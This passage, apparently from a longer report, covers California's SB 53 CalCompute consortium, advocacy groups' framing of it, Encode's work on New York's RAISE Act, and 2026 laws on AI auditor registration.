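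The plan for CalCompute, which would not itself supply any chips, is due on the same date if the Legislature has funded it. SB 53 calls for a 14-member consortium with seats for universities, technology experts, unions and public interest groups. The consortium must estimate the cost of building and running the cluster, suggest funding sources, and recommend who should be allowed to use it. It must also try to place CalCompute within the University of California, which supported the bill.

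Olle's statement in Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025) gave a different impression. She spoke of "creating CalCompute" and said the bill would make computing power available to researchers and entrepreneurs whom Big Tech had shut out. The release put CalCompute ahead of the safety rules, as the group had done when it first announced SB 1047. By that measure, the group got its favorite provision into law, but with the same funding condition as in SB 1047. The university may also accept private donations for the project, which revives the Future of Life Institute's worry about corporate donors.

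Encode has since worked on much more than SB 53. When Calvin spoke at Harvard in April 2026, the Berkman Klein Center's *Nathan Calvin* listed his subjects as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, OpenAI's restructuring and the fight to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. The RAISE Act is closely related to SB 53. The version New York's legislature had passed by September 2025 gave companies 72 hours to report an incident and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Those terms were far closer than SB 53's to what the sponsors had wanted in SB 1047.

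In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, had introduced AB 1405 in early 2025. As the Senate Judiciary Committee described it that April, the bill would have the state enroll AI auditors in a public register and hold them to minimum standards of transparency, confidentiality and ethical conduct. It would also protect some of the auditors' employees if they reported wrongdoing, a group that SB 53 left out. Encode and Economic Security California Action had sponsored two bills with mandatory audits, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and the requirement was dropped from SB 53. The Assembly committee had delayed SB 53's audits until 2030 because there were too few auditors, so a register of qualified auditors would remove one practical objection to proposing mandatory audits again.
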